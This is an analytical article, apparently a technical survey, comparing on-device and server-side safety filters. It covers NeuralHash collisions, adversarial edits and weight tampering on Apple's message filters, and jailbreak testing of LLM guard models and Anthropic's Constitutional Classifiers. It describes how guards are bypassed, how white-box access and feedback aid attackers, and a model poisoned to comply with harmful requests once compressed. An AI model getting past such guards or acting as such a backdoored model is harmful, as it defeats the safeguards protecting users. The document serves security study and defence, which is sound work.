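NeuralHash also missed many matches. The face collection contained at least 4,629 pictures that duplicated or closely resembled another, and only 1,559 produced a match. (The paper gives the share missed as 64.7%, but these counts come to 66.3%.) Some of the pairs were separate photographs of a person in nearly the same pose, which Apple did not intend NeuralHash to match, so the miss rate for true copies may be lower. Only identical hashes counted as matches. Accepting near matches would have reduced the misses but added false matches.

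These results seem to conflict with Apple's three errors in 100 million, partly because the two tests measured different things. The researchers compared every face with every other face, while Apple compared ordinary photographs with a fixed list. In the researchers' data, any two portraits had about one chance in 1.7 billion of sharing a hash. At that rate, roughly one innocent portrait in 1,700 would match a list of a million such portraits, far above the one in a million that Apple had assumed. Even so, a library of 10,000 portraits would contain about six false matches, well below the threshold of 30.

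Real abuse images are more varied than celebrity portraits, which are mostly frontal, and over 70% of the people in the collection are white. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold abuse images to help them test NeuralHash on those images, but had received no positive answer when they submitted the paper. Their study is good evidence that NeuralHash is much weaker on faces than the length of its hashes suggests, but it does not establish how many people Apple would have wrongly flagged.

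Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results. It acknowledged the problems and said it was looking for solutions. Apple had cancelled the scanning plan in December 2022, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it is for. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the version on Macs without explanation. The new version produced as many false matches as the old one on unblurred faces, and more on blurred faces.

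Running the model on a server would not have removed natural error. The researchers also tested PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash that many companies use on their servers to find abuse images. It uses no neural network, and its hashes are 12 times as long as NeuralHash's. Microsoft has not published how close two hashes must be to count as a match, so the researchers tried two settings from earlier work. The stricter setting produced one false match on the same faces and missed 24% of the near-duplicates. The looser setting produced 32 false matches and missed 18%.

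### What the second check could catch

Apple's safeguards worked against some of these harms and not others.

| Safeguard | Abuse image altered to evade | Harmless picture altered to match | Accidental false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted list of hashes | Little help, because anyone with a listed image can compute its hash | The framer must first obtain a listed image or its hash | No effect |
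| Threshold of 30 matches | No help, and a few unaltered images would also go unreported | The framer must plant about 30 pictures | Strong protection if errors are independent |
| Second hash on the server | Never runs | Rejects the picture unless it fools both hashes | Rejects most, if the two hashes make different mistakes |
| Human review | Never happens | Rejects a picture that is visibly harmless | Rejects a picture that is visibly harmless |

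The first column shows the main weakness of the hybrid design. Apple's servers could open a voucher only if the phone had found a match, so a picture that NeuralHash missed would never reach the second hash or the reviewers. Google's servers have the same weakness when a phishing page gets a low score in Chrome.

Educated Guesswork found no clear defence against evasion in Apple's design, and noted that Apple seemed to assume few people would try it, since they could turn off iCloud Photos instead. Frequent changes to NeuralHash would probably have helped, but Apple had promised to ship the model and the list only as part of the operating system, so that it could not send a special list to one person.

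The second hash could have worked well against forced matches as long as attackers did not have a copy. Without one, they could not compute its gradients or test pictures on it directly. Testing through Apple's own system would have been slow and risky, because each trial needed an account with enough matches to pass the threshold, and a picture that passed the second hash would go to a reviewer. However, a hash kept on a server can still leak. Microsoft never published PhotoDNA, but leaked code let Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel run it as often as they liked.

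Keeping the second hash secret would achieve little if it made its mistakes on the same pictures as NeuralHash, because a framer could then work on NeuralHash alone and rely on the collisions transferring. Educated Guesswork gives the extreme case of a second hash computed from the first hash's output. Its codes would look completely different, yet any two pictures that collided under NeuralHash would also collide under it.

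There is a little evidence on each side. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* reported that Brad Dwyer of the computer-vision company Roboflow ran the first published collision through OpenAI's image model CLIP, which distinguished the two pictures. That was one pair, and its maker had not tried to fool CLIP. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that alterations which confuse one perceptual hash often confuse others, and cites work by Hao and colleagues that evaded several at once. But evasion only requires moving a picture away from its old hash, while someone trying to frame a user has to make a picture match the target hash in both systems. Such a match should transfer much less easily, just as attacks through surrogates on mobile models rarely produced a chosen wrong label.

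Nobody outside Apple could check whether the second hash differed enough from the first. Apple said people could trust the system because they could inspect the software on the phone, but the server's part worked only if it stayed secret. Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple publish statistics on how often the two hashes made the same mistake, which would have given outsiders some evidence without revealing the algorithm.

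If a forced match fooled both hashes, the reviewers would still have seen a small copy of a harmless picture. They would probably have prevented most false reports to the police, unless attackers sent so many pictures that the staff could not keep up. Educated Guesswork points out that a cryptographic hash would have made forgery practically impossible, and the second hash and review unnecessary. But any change to a file would have evaded it. Whether that would be a bad trade depends on how many of the abuse images in circulation are exact copies, for which Educated Guesswork reports no known published figures.

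Apple could have avoided exposing the model by running the whole check on its servers, as most large companies did. According to Michael Tsai's blog, it already had access to the photographs in iCloud in 2021. Checking on the server would not have stopped every evader, since Hao and colleagues showed that a limited number of queries can be enough to evade a server's check. Apple would also have had to examine everyone's photographs, whereas under its hybrid design it would have learned nothing about the pictures in an account below the threshold.

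## Apple's built-in models: filtering text messages and altering weights

NeuralHash is one of hundreds of models that Apple builds into its systems. Others sort text messages, choose which suggestions to display and predict when a battery should finish charging. In their 2026 study, Agyemang and Asante tested many of these models and rewrote parts of two of them. This is called weight tampering, and it lets an attacker control a model's answers by changing the numbers inside it. It works on ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to alter a photograph or a message, but must be able to change a file that Apple's operating system protects.

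### The files and the attackers

More than half of the study's 1,137 model files came from publicly downloadable copies of Apple's operating systems. The rest came from an old iPhone X and a simulated iPhone that the researchers had jailbroken. The total includes duplicates, so a model that Apple ships on the iPhone, iPad and Apple TV is counted several times.

The count of 368 files with readable weights is approximate because the researchers sampled part of each file and checked whether it looked like a list of ordinary numbers. The count is based on 281 separate weight files, 43 of which passed only because the sample held a single repeated value. The check may also have missed readable weights outside the sampled parts. The researchers converted 155 models from Apple's compiled format into one that runs on an ordinary computer, where they could test them without a phone.

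The study considers three kinds of attacker: a remote sender, an ordinary app, and a root user, who has the highest level of access to a running system. What a root user can do depends on whether they also control the boot process, which checks and starts the operating system.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What the study demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sender | Choose the texts or pictures that a model judges | Altered texts changed the labels that copied filters gave |
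| Ordinary app | Run the models it can read, but not change system files | Loading one of Apple's models crashed the app that loaded it |
| Root user without control of the boot process | Read every model and change files outside the protected system volume | No change to a built-in model |
| Root user with control of the boot process | Change the built-in models as well | Small edits to two models changed their predictions |

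The root user may be the phone's owner or an intruder. The remote sender has the least access, but the researchers consider this attacker the most important for features such as spam filtering. They exclude anyone who could tamper with Apple's updates.

### Sorting text messages

Apple's text filter sorts messages from unknown senders into Transactions, such as order confirmations and bank notices, and Promotions. According to Apple's *Text Message Filtering & Privacy* (2025), the filter is on by default in Brazil and India and sends nothing to Apple. It stops filtering a sender's messages once the recipient has replied three times or saved the sender as a contact.

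The researchers ran a copy of the model for Indian English on 20 messages, and it classified all of them correctly. They then edited the messages in ways a reader could not see, which changed 13 of the 20 verdicts. A spammer with a copy of the model could use such edits in a sender attack.

Not all of those changes would help a spammer. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the set contained ten promotional messages and ten transactional ones, so at least three of the 13 changes must have made a transactional message look promotional. The paper's wording, however, suggests that every change produced a transactional label.

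Twenty messages is also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from real texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The study includes more than 82,000 trials, but many of them involve models that work from the phone's own records, and the trials of this filter reuse the same 20 messages.

Another model sorts transactional messages into groups such as orders and finance. The same invisible changes altered its label for 10 of the 20 messages, which limits its value as a second check. Only two messages kept their original label from both models.

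For US English, Apple uses a different design in which the model receives numbers instead of text. The researchers could not find the software that converts the text to numbers, so they built a substitute that gave each character an arbitrary but fixed set of numbers. With this substitute, invisible changes altered 14 of 20 verdicts.

Agyemang and Asante call that figure an approximate upper limit for the real filter, but it may not be one. With the substitute, the model receives numbers unlike those it was trained on, so its classifications may have meant little even before the attack. The companion model that sorts US messages into groups changed its answer in only 1% of trials with the same substitute. Neither figure is a good estimate of what would happen on an American's phone.

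The researchers also wrote ten phishing messages and gave them to the filters unaltered. Depending on the model, the filters labelled 8 or 9 of them transactional. This is less surprising given that neither label means "fraud" and phishing messages usually imitate banks or delivery companies. The researchers conclude that the filter detects advertising rather than phishing. A criminal may therefore not need an attack to get a fake bank notice labelled transactional, but an advertiser might need one to keep a message out of the Promotions folder.

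All these results are labels from copied models and do not show where a phone would have put the messages. Apple's *View and recover spam messages on your iPhone* describes a separate setting in iOS 26, on by default, that moves suspected junk to a Spam folder. Recipients get no notification of such a message and cannot open its links until they move it to the inbox. Public documents do not make clear whether this setting uses any of the models in the study, so a phishing text with a transactional label might still have ended up in Spam. Apple (2025) presents the spam setting as protection against scams, so its error rate would matter more than the sorting filter's, but the study did not measure it.

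The researchers suggest cleaning up each message first, so that the model reads only what the recipient sees. They did not test this. The cleanup would address the invisible changes but not the unaltered phishing messages.

Apple also lets people install text filters from other companies. It warns that the provider of such a filter can read every text from an unknown sender, including verification codes from banks. But a provider that classified the texts on its own server could also notice repeated attempts to evade the filter.

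### The same file on many devices

The researchers compared cryptographic hashes to find which Apple products share models. All 22 iPad files in one common format matched their iPhone counterparts. Of 100 compiled models on Apple TV, 51 were exact copies of models from other Apple systems, and another 33 had matching descriptions.

A message that fools such a model on one device should get the same verdict on any device that uses the same file. When the researchers tested the same invisible changes on the iPhone, iPad and virtual-iPhone copies of the Indian English filter, the outputs were identical, so the three tests count as one result. Four of the six text-filter files in one format on an old iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were also identical to files in iOS 26.1, so someone could use a discarded phone to prepare messages for people with new ones.

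Apple's filter varies by region, so a message that fools the Indian version won't necessarily fool the American one. Sharing the same model file across devices also helps a tamperer less than a sender, because the tamperer has to gain control of each device separately, even though an altered model would work on every device that uses the original.

### A change of 16 bytes

The researchers altered a small model that helps the iPhone choose between grouping events together and showing the most recent one. After they overwrote 16 bytes of its weights, the model's choice changed from grouping to the most recent event on seven of eight test inputs. On the eighth, it rated the two options as equally likely. They also changed 64 bytes of a model that predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, which reversed its answer on every test input.

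Sixteen bytes hold only four of the model's weights, but the whole weight file is 208 bytes long, so the result cannot show how large a change a nudity filter with millions of weights would need. Other research suggests that size offers little protection. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by changing 13 bits, which is less than two bytes. Another attack reduced the accuracy of a language model with eight billion weights from 67.3% to 0% by changing three bits. Both attacks searched for the bits that would do the most damage.

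An attacker who sabotages a safety filter would probably want a subtle failure, since users may notice a filter that gets everything wrong. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, an attack that adds a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it or using its training data. Such a method could make a filter ignore one kind of picture while still catching others. Anyone who can write to the model file can also replace it entirely, so the attacker's access to the device matters more than the number of bytes changed.

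The Apple experiment did not show an effect on the phone's owner. The researchers loaded the altered models and recorded their predictions, but did not observe the phone displaying a different suggestion. Neither model was a safety filter, and both ran on the jailbroken virtual phone.

### What the sealed system volume protects

The edit would fail on an iPhone that hasn't been jailbroken. The operating system and many of its models are on a read-only volume called the signed system volume. Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains that the system stores a hash of all the data there, then hashes those hashes, level by level, until a single value covers everything. Apple signs this value, called the seal. Changing one byte of a model would change its hash and every hash above it, so the seal would no longer match.

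The iPhone checks the seal each time it starts. It also hashes data while reading it from storage and rejects any that does not match. A root user who does not control the boot process can therefore read the built-in models but cannot rewrite them.

This seems to contradict Agyemang and Asante, who report that they observed no integrity check while the models were running, but the two accounts mostly describe different situations. Apple's check is part of the storage system and applies to every protected file. The researchers had turned off that protection on a jailbroken device, and found that the software that runs the models had no check of its own. Their finding does not show that a stock iPhone would accept an altered model.

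Restarting the virtual phone restored the seal and the models' original predictions. The researchers argue that an attacker who controls the boot process could make such a change permanent, but they did not demonstrate it. They also started with an already jailbroken phone, so the experiment does not show how hard it would be to gain the same control over a current iPhone.

The seal also does not cover the models that Apple delivers separately, outside the system volume. It protects data in storage, but not the copy in memory after the phone has read it. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes further protections that hold even against an attacker who can write to the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. As described, they mainly control which code can run. A model's weights are data, so such an attacker might be able to change them in memory, or change what an app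 does with the model's verdict.

Apple lets users turn the protection off on a Mac, but not on an iPhone or iPad. The Mac user must accept a lower security mode and not be using FileVault, Apple's disk encryption.

Agyemang and Asante recommend checking each model's hash when the system loads it. This would have caught all their edits to the models, but an attacker who controls the operating system could also remove the check. Having a remote server verify the system through attestation would at least not rely entirely on the altered system to check itself.

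### When tampering crosses a security boundary

The researchers sent Apple three reports. One described how a hand-gesture model crashed any app that loaded it. The others covered internal build labels and a storage address that Apple had left in its files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because the findings crossed no security boundary. It wrote of the crash that "it only crashes your own application process", and the researchers agreed.

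The researchers left two findings out of their report to Apple: the weight tampering, because it requires root access, and the phishing result, because it concerns the filter's accuracy. Apple's reply therefore does not cover the findings most relevant to safety filters, though its published rules suggest how it might respond. Apple rewards only exploitable bugs that could threaten real users on a device with a standard configuration, which a jailbroken virtual phone does not have. The reward categories depend on what an attacker gains, such as control of the kernel or access to private data. None covers a wrong verdict from a classifier, although Apple will consider other problems that affect users' security.

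Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data that a system trusts to different degrees. For example, a boundary separates one user's files from another user. But Microsoft recognises no boundary between a Windows administrator and the main kernel, because an administrator can already turn off security features. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* takes a similar view of anyone who can log in as the computer's user, on the grounds that no application can defend itself against such a person.

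This reasoning works well for owners who alter a filter that serves only themselves, because they gain no power over anyone else and could often have turned the filter off in the settings. It works less well for owners who study a copy of the model to fool other people's filters. Copying the model may not cross a boundary, and sending a text does not, but the recipient can still be harmed.

An intruder has to cross a security boundary before reaching the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups have been fully compromising iPhones since at least November 2025. It makes sense for Apple to concentrate on the flaws that let them in, because someone with that much access can probably read the owner's messages, and that is likely to be worth more to them than disabling a spam filter.

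Still, what an intruder can do afterwards matters to the victim. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reports that researchers at the security company SafeBreach objected to Microsoft's narrow definition because it takes too little account of malware that already has administrator rights and uses them to neutralise other protections. An altered filter could similarly do damage if its owner kept trusting it.

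The position is weakest when one person relies on a filter to restrain another. In March 2021, Andreas Jagersberger and Ro Achterberg told Apple about a way around the website restrictions in Screen Time, its parental controls. The bypass required only some extra characters in the address bar, with no machine learning or jailbreak. AppleInsider's *Apple promises to finally fix Screen Time bug* reports that Apple did not consider it a security issue. When the pair reported it again that August, Apple replied that "we do not see any actual security implications".

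Apple promised a fix in 2024, after Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the flaw. Stern had used it to reach pornography and violent images on her son's restricted iPad, according to Fox Business' *Apple took three years to fix bug*. A spokesperson still said it was not a security vulnerability. But NVD's *CVE-2024-44206* (2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a way for users to bypass some web content restrictions, fixed in iOS 17.6. STAR Labs' *CVE-2024-44206* credits the discovery to Jagersberger and Achterberg, so this is almost certainly the flaw that Apple had twice dismissed.

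The flaw gave the child using the iPad access to nothing that the device's owner could not already see, but it defeated the purpose of the parent's restriction. Chromium makes an exception for some restrictions of this kind. An employee getting around an employer's policy in Chrome is generally not a security bug, but it may be one on ChromeOS, because Google controls that operating system and can enforce the policy more strongly there. Apple has similar control over the iPhone, whose users cannot turn off the sealed volume.

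Chromium also distinguishes between a filter that misses something and one that fails to enforce its decision. Chrome's failure to recognise a phishing site is generally not a security bug, but a site's ability to get past the red warning page without the user's help is. By that standard, failing to recognise a nude picture on a child's iPhone would be an ordinary error, and a way to open a blurred one without the parent's passcode would be a security flaw. Tampering with the filter's weights would also be a security flaw, because it defeats a restriction the parent set. A picture that a stranger has altered to fool the filter is harder to classify, because the stranger has caused the error deliberately but hasn't broken into the phone.

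## Guard models for language models, on phones and on servers

A guard model is a safety filter for a language model, the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's answers. A vendor can put the guard on a phone, behind an interface that the phone's maker controls, or on a server. As with photo and phishing filters, the location affects whether an attacker can copy the guard and test it in private. Unlike a nudity filter, which judges pictures that already exist, a guard screens exchanges between a person and a model that might write something harmful, so anyone who can run the model without the guard doesn't need to fool it.

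### Screening the prompt and the answer

Guards are often language models themselves, like those in the series that Meta began with *Llama Guard* (2023). The developer gives the guard the conversation and a list of forbidden categories of content. The guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. Ordinary software acts on this verdict, for instance by replacing the answer with a refusal.

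Many systems check the prompt and then the answer. A question about household chemicals should pass the first check, but if the language model replied with instructions for making a poison, the second could block the reply.

A guard model covers only the categories on its list. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3-1B on prompts that try to talk a chatbot out of its rules, and the guard rated essentially all of them safe. None of its 14 categories includes such prompts, whose wording is often harmless in itself. The paper calls this a mismatch between the guard and the task. Checking the chatbot's answers might still have caught some of the harm.

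| | Open guard on a phone | Apple's built-in filters | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the guard? | Anyone | Someone able to extract it from their own device | Nobody outside, unless it leaks |
| Can the user run the language model without the guard? | Yes, if the model is on the phone too | Not through Apple's interface | No |
| Who can see failed attempts? | The phone's owner | The device's owner | Anthropic |
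| How does a repair arrive? | In a new download | In a system update | As a change on the server |

### Guards that fit on a phone

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's researchers made a guard small enough for a phone. They started with a language model of about 1.2 billion weights and removed the parts that contributed least, which reduced its 16 layers to 12. They stored most of the remaining weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. The original model could output any of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but a guard needs only 20, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers, so they dropped the rest. They also trained the small model to imitate a guard with eight billion weights. The compressed guard takes up 440 MB, compared with 2.8 GB for the uncompressed one, and starts its verdict within 2.5 seconds on a Motorola phone.

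The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score. It combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect guard scores 1. In English, the phone guard scored 0.904 and flagged 8.4% of the harmless items. The uncompressed version scored 0.899 and flagged 9.0%, while the guard with eight billion weights scored 0.939 and flagged 4.0%. Compression therefore did not worsen the results in English, but the small model raised about twice as many false alarms as the large one.

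The results in other languages are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says the compressed guard matched or beat the uncompressed one's F1 score in five of eight languages, but the listed scores show this in only four. In six of the eight, compression also increased the share of harmless items flagged. In French, that share rose from 1.2% to 7.2%.

All these figures come from Meta's own test set, and a guard may do worse on other data. The original Llama Guard, scored on a different measure, got 0.945 on its own test prompts but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, an outside dataset. That was still better than the other tools in the comparison.

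Fedorov and colleagues built their guard for routine moderation on devices with little memory. They warn that adversarial inputs might get past it, but they report no tests against an attacker.

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more specific threat. Developers usually compress language models for phones, which can weaken the models' safety training. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a model that refuses harmful questions at full precision but answers them once compressed. People who downloaded it might unknowingly get a chatbot with few limits. The researchers therefore made their guard a separate classifier that does not rely on the language model to refuse harmful questions.

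The guard has 15 million weights, about one seventy-fifth as many as Meta's phone guard. It uses only the prompt to determine whether the language model should answer. This took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones. In tests with seven small language models, the guard prevented about 87% of the unsafe answers.

Nakka and colleagues also report 94% filtering accuracy, second only to Google's ShieldGemma, a guard more than 100 times as large. But both sets of test prompts contained only harmful requests, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The evidence about harmless prompts comes from the researchers' own balanced dataset, on which the guard classified 97.75% of prompts correctly.

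Some of the test prompts used known jailbreak methods, but none targeted this guard. An attacker would have a good starting point, because the researchers published their data and code, and the guard is a retrained version of a public model.

In the paper's scenario, the phone's owner is at first the victim of a bad download, but becomes the attacker when they discover that the chatbot will answer anything and begin to use it maliciously. The owner can then simply install a chat app that has no guard. The researchers' test app could turn the guard off so that they could compare answers with and without it.

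Small guards are improving quickly. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that guards with 86 million and 304 million weights performed similarly to one built on a model with eight billion. The 304-million-weight guard had an F1 score of 87.5% on one benchmark, or 82.1% when trained on data from a different collection. Vendors thus have less and less reason to run guards on servers for accuracy alone.

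### Guards that anyone can download

Because Meta publishes Llama Guard's weights, anyone can have white-box access to it, even when a company runs it only in the cloud. An attacker can refine a prompt against an identical copy and send the company only the finished version. If the company retrained the guard on private data, the attacker's copy would no longer match it exactly, but attacks on image classifiers have often worked across models built on the same public base.

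Attackers may not need a guard's weights. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that many open guards often failed against existing attacks. The best filter they tested was Gemma 2, an ordinary open language model, given a few examples of what to block. Publishing a guard also lets outsiders find weaknesses, such as the gap in Llama Guard's categories, before they rely on it.

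If the language model is also free to download, its owner can run it without a guard and has no need to evade one. Similarly, a phone's owner can change the code that blurs a picture instead of evading the classifier. An open guard is still useful when the people it restrains cannot reach the language model directly, as with the customers of a company's chatbot. It is also useful to an owner who wants it, such as someone worried about a model from an unknown source.

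### Apple's filters and the interface around them

Apple's recent devices include a language model with about three billion weights. Other companies' apps reach it through the Foundation Models framework, which according to Apple (2025) enforces a basic level of safety. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that filters check the model's output and its input, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and the model's calls to outside tools. If a filter blocks something, the app receives an error, and the developer decides what to tell the user.

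The output filter is there partly to catch harmful answers to prompts crafted to get past the input filter. The language model can also refuse by itself. *Foundation Models*, a health app developer's post about a test version of iOS 27, describes prompts that passed the filter but that the model would not answer.

Apple's interface stops an ordinary app from leaving out the filter, which the app could do with an open guard. But a developer can still try prompts in bulk on their own device, where Apple does not see the failed attempts.

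Developers can also relax the filter for some tasks that transform text. The post *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a snooker app in development, where the filter blocked a harmless question about the player Judd Trump. The relaxed setting solved the problem for plain text, but not for the structured output the app needed.

Since June 2026, developers have been able to use any other language model through the same framework, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*. A developer who finds Apple's filter too strict can therefore switch to a model with a different guard or none, so the filter does not limit what people can do with other language models on an iPhone.

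It probably matters most when the device's owner is the victim. An app might give the model an email or a web page to summarise, and its writer could try to influence the result, much as in a sender attack. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reports that researchers at RSAC, which runs a security conference, got past Apple's protections in 76% of tests with 100 random prompts. It also reports that the researchers told Apple in October 2025 and that Apple hardened the system in March 2026.

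The same updates were also meant to make the filter block less harmless content. Apple depends heavily on developers to find such errors, and in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* a member of its staff asks them to send in prompts that the filter has wrongly blocked. Developers have good reason to report these false alarms, but people who get a harmful prompt through have no good reason to report it. If Apple relied on these reports alone, it would learn much more about false alarms than about the harmful prompts its filter misses.

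Moving the filter to a server would not necessarily solve this. Apple also runs larger language models on servers it designed, which it says never store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple. A filter there would be harder to copy, but the privacy rule would make it hard for Apple to notice someone who kept probing the filter.

### Anthropic's server-side classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, keeps both the models and their classifiers on servers. Outsiders can reach the models only through the classifiers, so attackers have a reason to try to fool the classifiers.

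*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Its "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses the list to write example conversations, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. One classifier classifies the prompt, and another rescores the answer after every token so that the system can stop the answer partway through.

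The researchers were most concerned about a universal bypass, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. (They call it a universal jailbreak, which is unrelated to jailbreaking a phone.) Someone without expertise would need answers to many questions to make a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass of a prototype guarded by a classifier. It invited 405 people, and the 183 who actively took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report at first seemed to succeed, but only because the surrounding software mistakenly kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The code that acts on a classifier's output therefore needs checking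 even when it runs on a server.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version and tested it on automatically generated attacks. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The second version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and required 23.7% more computing. The paper's abstract gives these two increases soon after it mentions 3,000 hours of testing, but that testing was done on the prototype.

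In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a system to answer eight forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal bypass.

The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the system. The demonstration therefore tested the classifiers without some of the main advantages of running them on a server.

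Paid testing continued from May 2025 on a newer model, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first system's output classifier could not see the prompt, and that attackers had taken advantage of this. In the new system, one classifier judges the answer together with the prompt.

This was more expensive, so the researchers added a cheap first stage called a linear probe. While writing an answer, a language model computes a long list of internal numbers called activations, *a*. The probe multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

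x = w · a + b

It then converts *x* into a score with the same formula that Chrome used for its phishing rules. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the language model has already computed the activations. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to determine whether to refuse. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 conversations that reached the larger classifier.

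The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Test attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
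| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the cost has fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for greater security is weaker, because it depends on a single failure in about 1,700 hours of testing. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of one or none would still have been about 12%. The systems also guarded different language models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

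Nobody found a universal bypass of the final system. Participants in the reward programme had not found one for the third system in the table either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a bypass therefore depends partly on who does the testing. Even a successful attack may produce poor answers. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one kind of attack and to 32% under another.

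False refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary implies. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure is an increase over an unguarded model and the second is a share of all traffic. As a share of all traffic, the older design's rate was 0.073%, so the drop was about a third. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the system flagged correctly. It comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on real traffic without refusing any requests.

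This rate is not comparable to the much higher 8.4% for Meta's phone guard. It was measured on ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, while Meta measured false alarms on a test set made for judging guards, with 14 categories of harm. Neither developer has published a test of both kinds of guard on the same conversations.

### What these rates say about secrecy

The people who tested Anthropic's classifiers could submit prompts but did not have the weights. Their results show how well the classifiers resisted black-box attacks, but not how much of that resistance depended on keeping the weights secret. To measure that, Anthropic would have to give some testers the weights and compare their results with those of testers without them. Anthropic argues that its probe is hard to fool because attackers have little control over a language model's internal activations. That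 argument is weaker when an attacker has the language model's weights and can compute how each change to a prompt affects the activations.

McKenzie and colleagues provide some evidence on transfer. Attackers who could query a pipeline of safeguards succeeded 71% of the time, while those who had no access to it and had to develop their attack on another system succeeded 33% of the time. The difference mostly reflects the value of feedback, because the first group could see which layer had blocked each attempt. It does not measure how much protection secret weights provide, because neither group had white-box access to the target.

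The rates also don't predict how often an attack would succeed against Claude or another commercial system. The researchers built their pipeline from open models that were probably much smaller than commercial ones, and they trained its filters less extensively than Anthropic trained its own. But they let the filters flag 15% of harmless requests, far more than a company could accept, which should have made the attacks harder. They tested only English questions about weapons.

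McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers hide which layer blocked a request and keep their filter models strictly separate from public ones. A company that puts a small version of its server guard on customers' phones would go against the second recommendation.

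## Hiding and locking the model: obfuscation, secure hardware and remote checks

A vendor that has to put its filter on customers' phones can still try to hide the weights or make the model work only on approved devices. Most methods for doing this come from research on model theft and have a limited aim. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models on users' devices, describes the goal as turning white-box attacks into black-box ones. That goal doesn't include stopping black-box attacks, which are possible even when a model runs on its owner's server.

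For a safety filter, that comparison leaves out query control, which only a server provides. On a phone with hidden weights, the attacker loses access to the gradient but can still test any number of pictures. According to NIST, recent black-box methods need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take under two minutes at a tenth of a second per picture.

Hiding the model also doesn't protect the code that acts on its output, which an owner can change without touching the weights. Research on model theft mostly sets this problem aside. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the device's owner runs the system as designed and only tries to read the model. That assumption is reasonable for a thief who wants a working copy, but not for an owner who wants to disable the filter.

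### Disguising the model

Obfuscation changes how a model looks without changing its answers. Suppose a very small model multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another:

y = w2 · w1 · x

The developer can ship 5 · w1 and w2 / 5 instead. Both stored numbers differ from the originals, but the output is the same. Real schemes are more elaborate, though the disguised model still has to compute the original function. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues treat this as the basic limit of obfuscation, because the hidden parts have to work together whenever the model runs, and someone observing the running app may be able to recover them.

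An attacker who wants to create adversarial examples may not need to recover anything. The gradient of y with respect to x is w2 · w1 in both versions, so the disguised model is as useful as the original to anyone who can load it into software that computes gradients. Obfuscation helps against a sender attack mainly by making the model harder to load into that software. Unusual operations can do this, as they did for 18 of the 244 Android models that researchers tried to convert.

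The table gives results that Huang and colleagues collected for obfuscation and for two methods that tie a model to a key or a chip.
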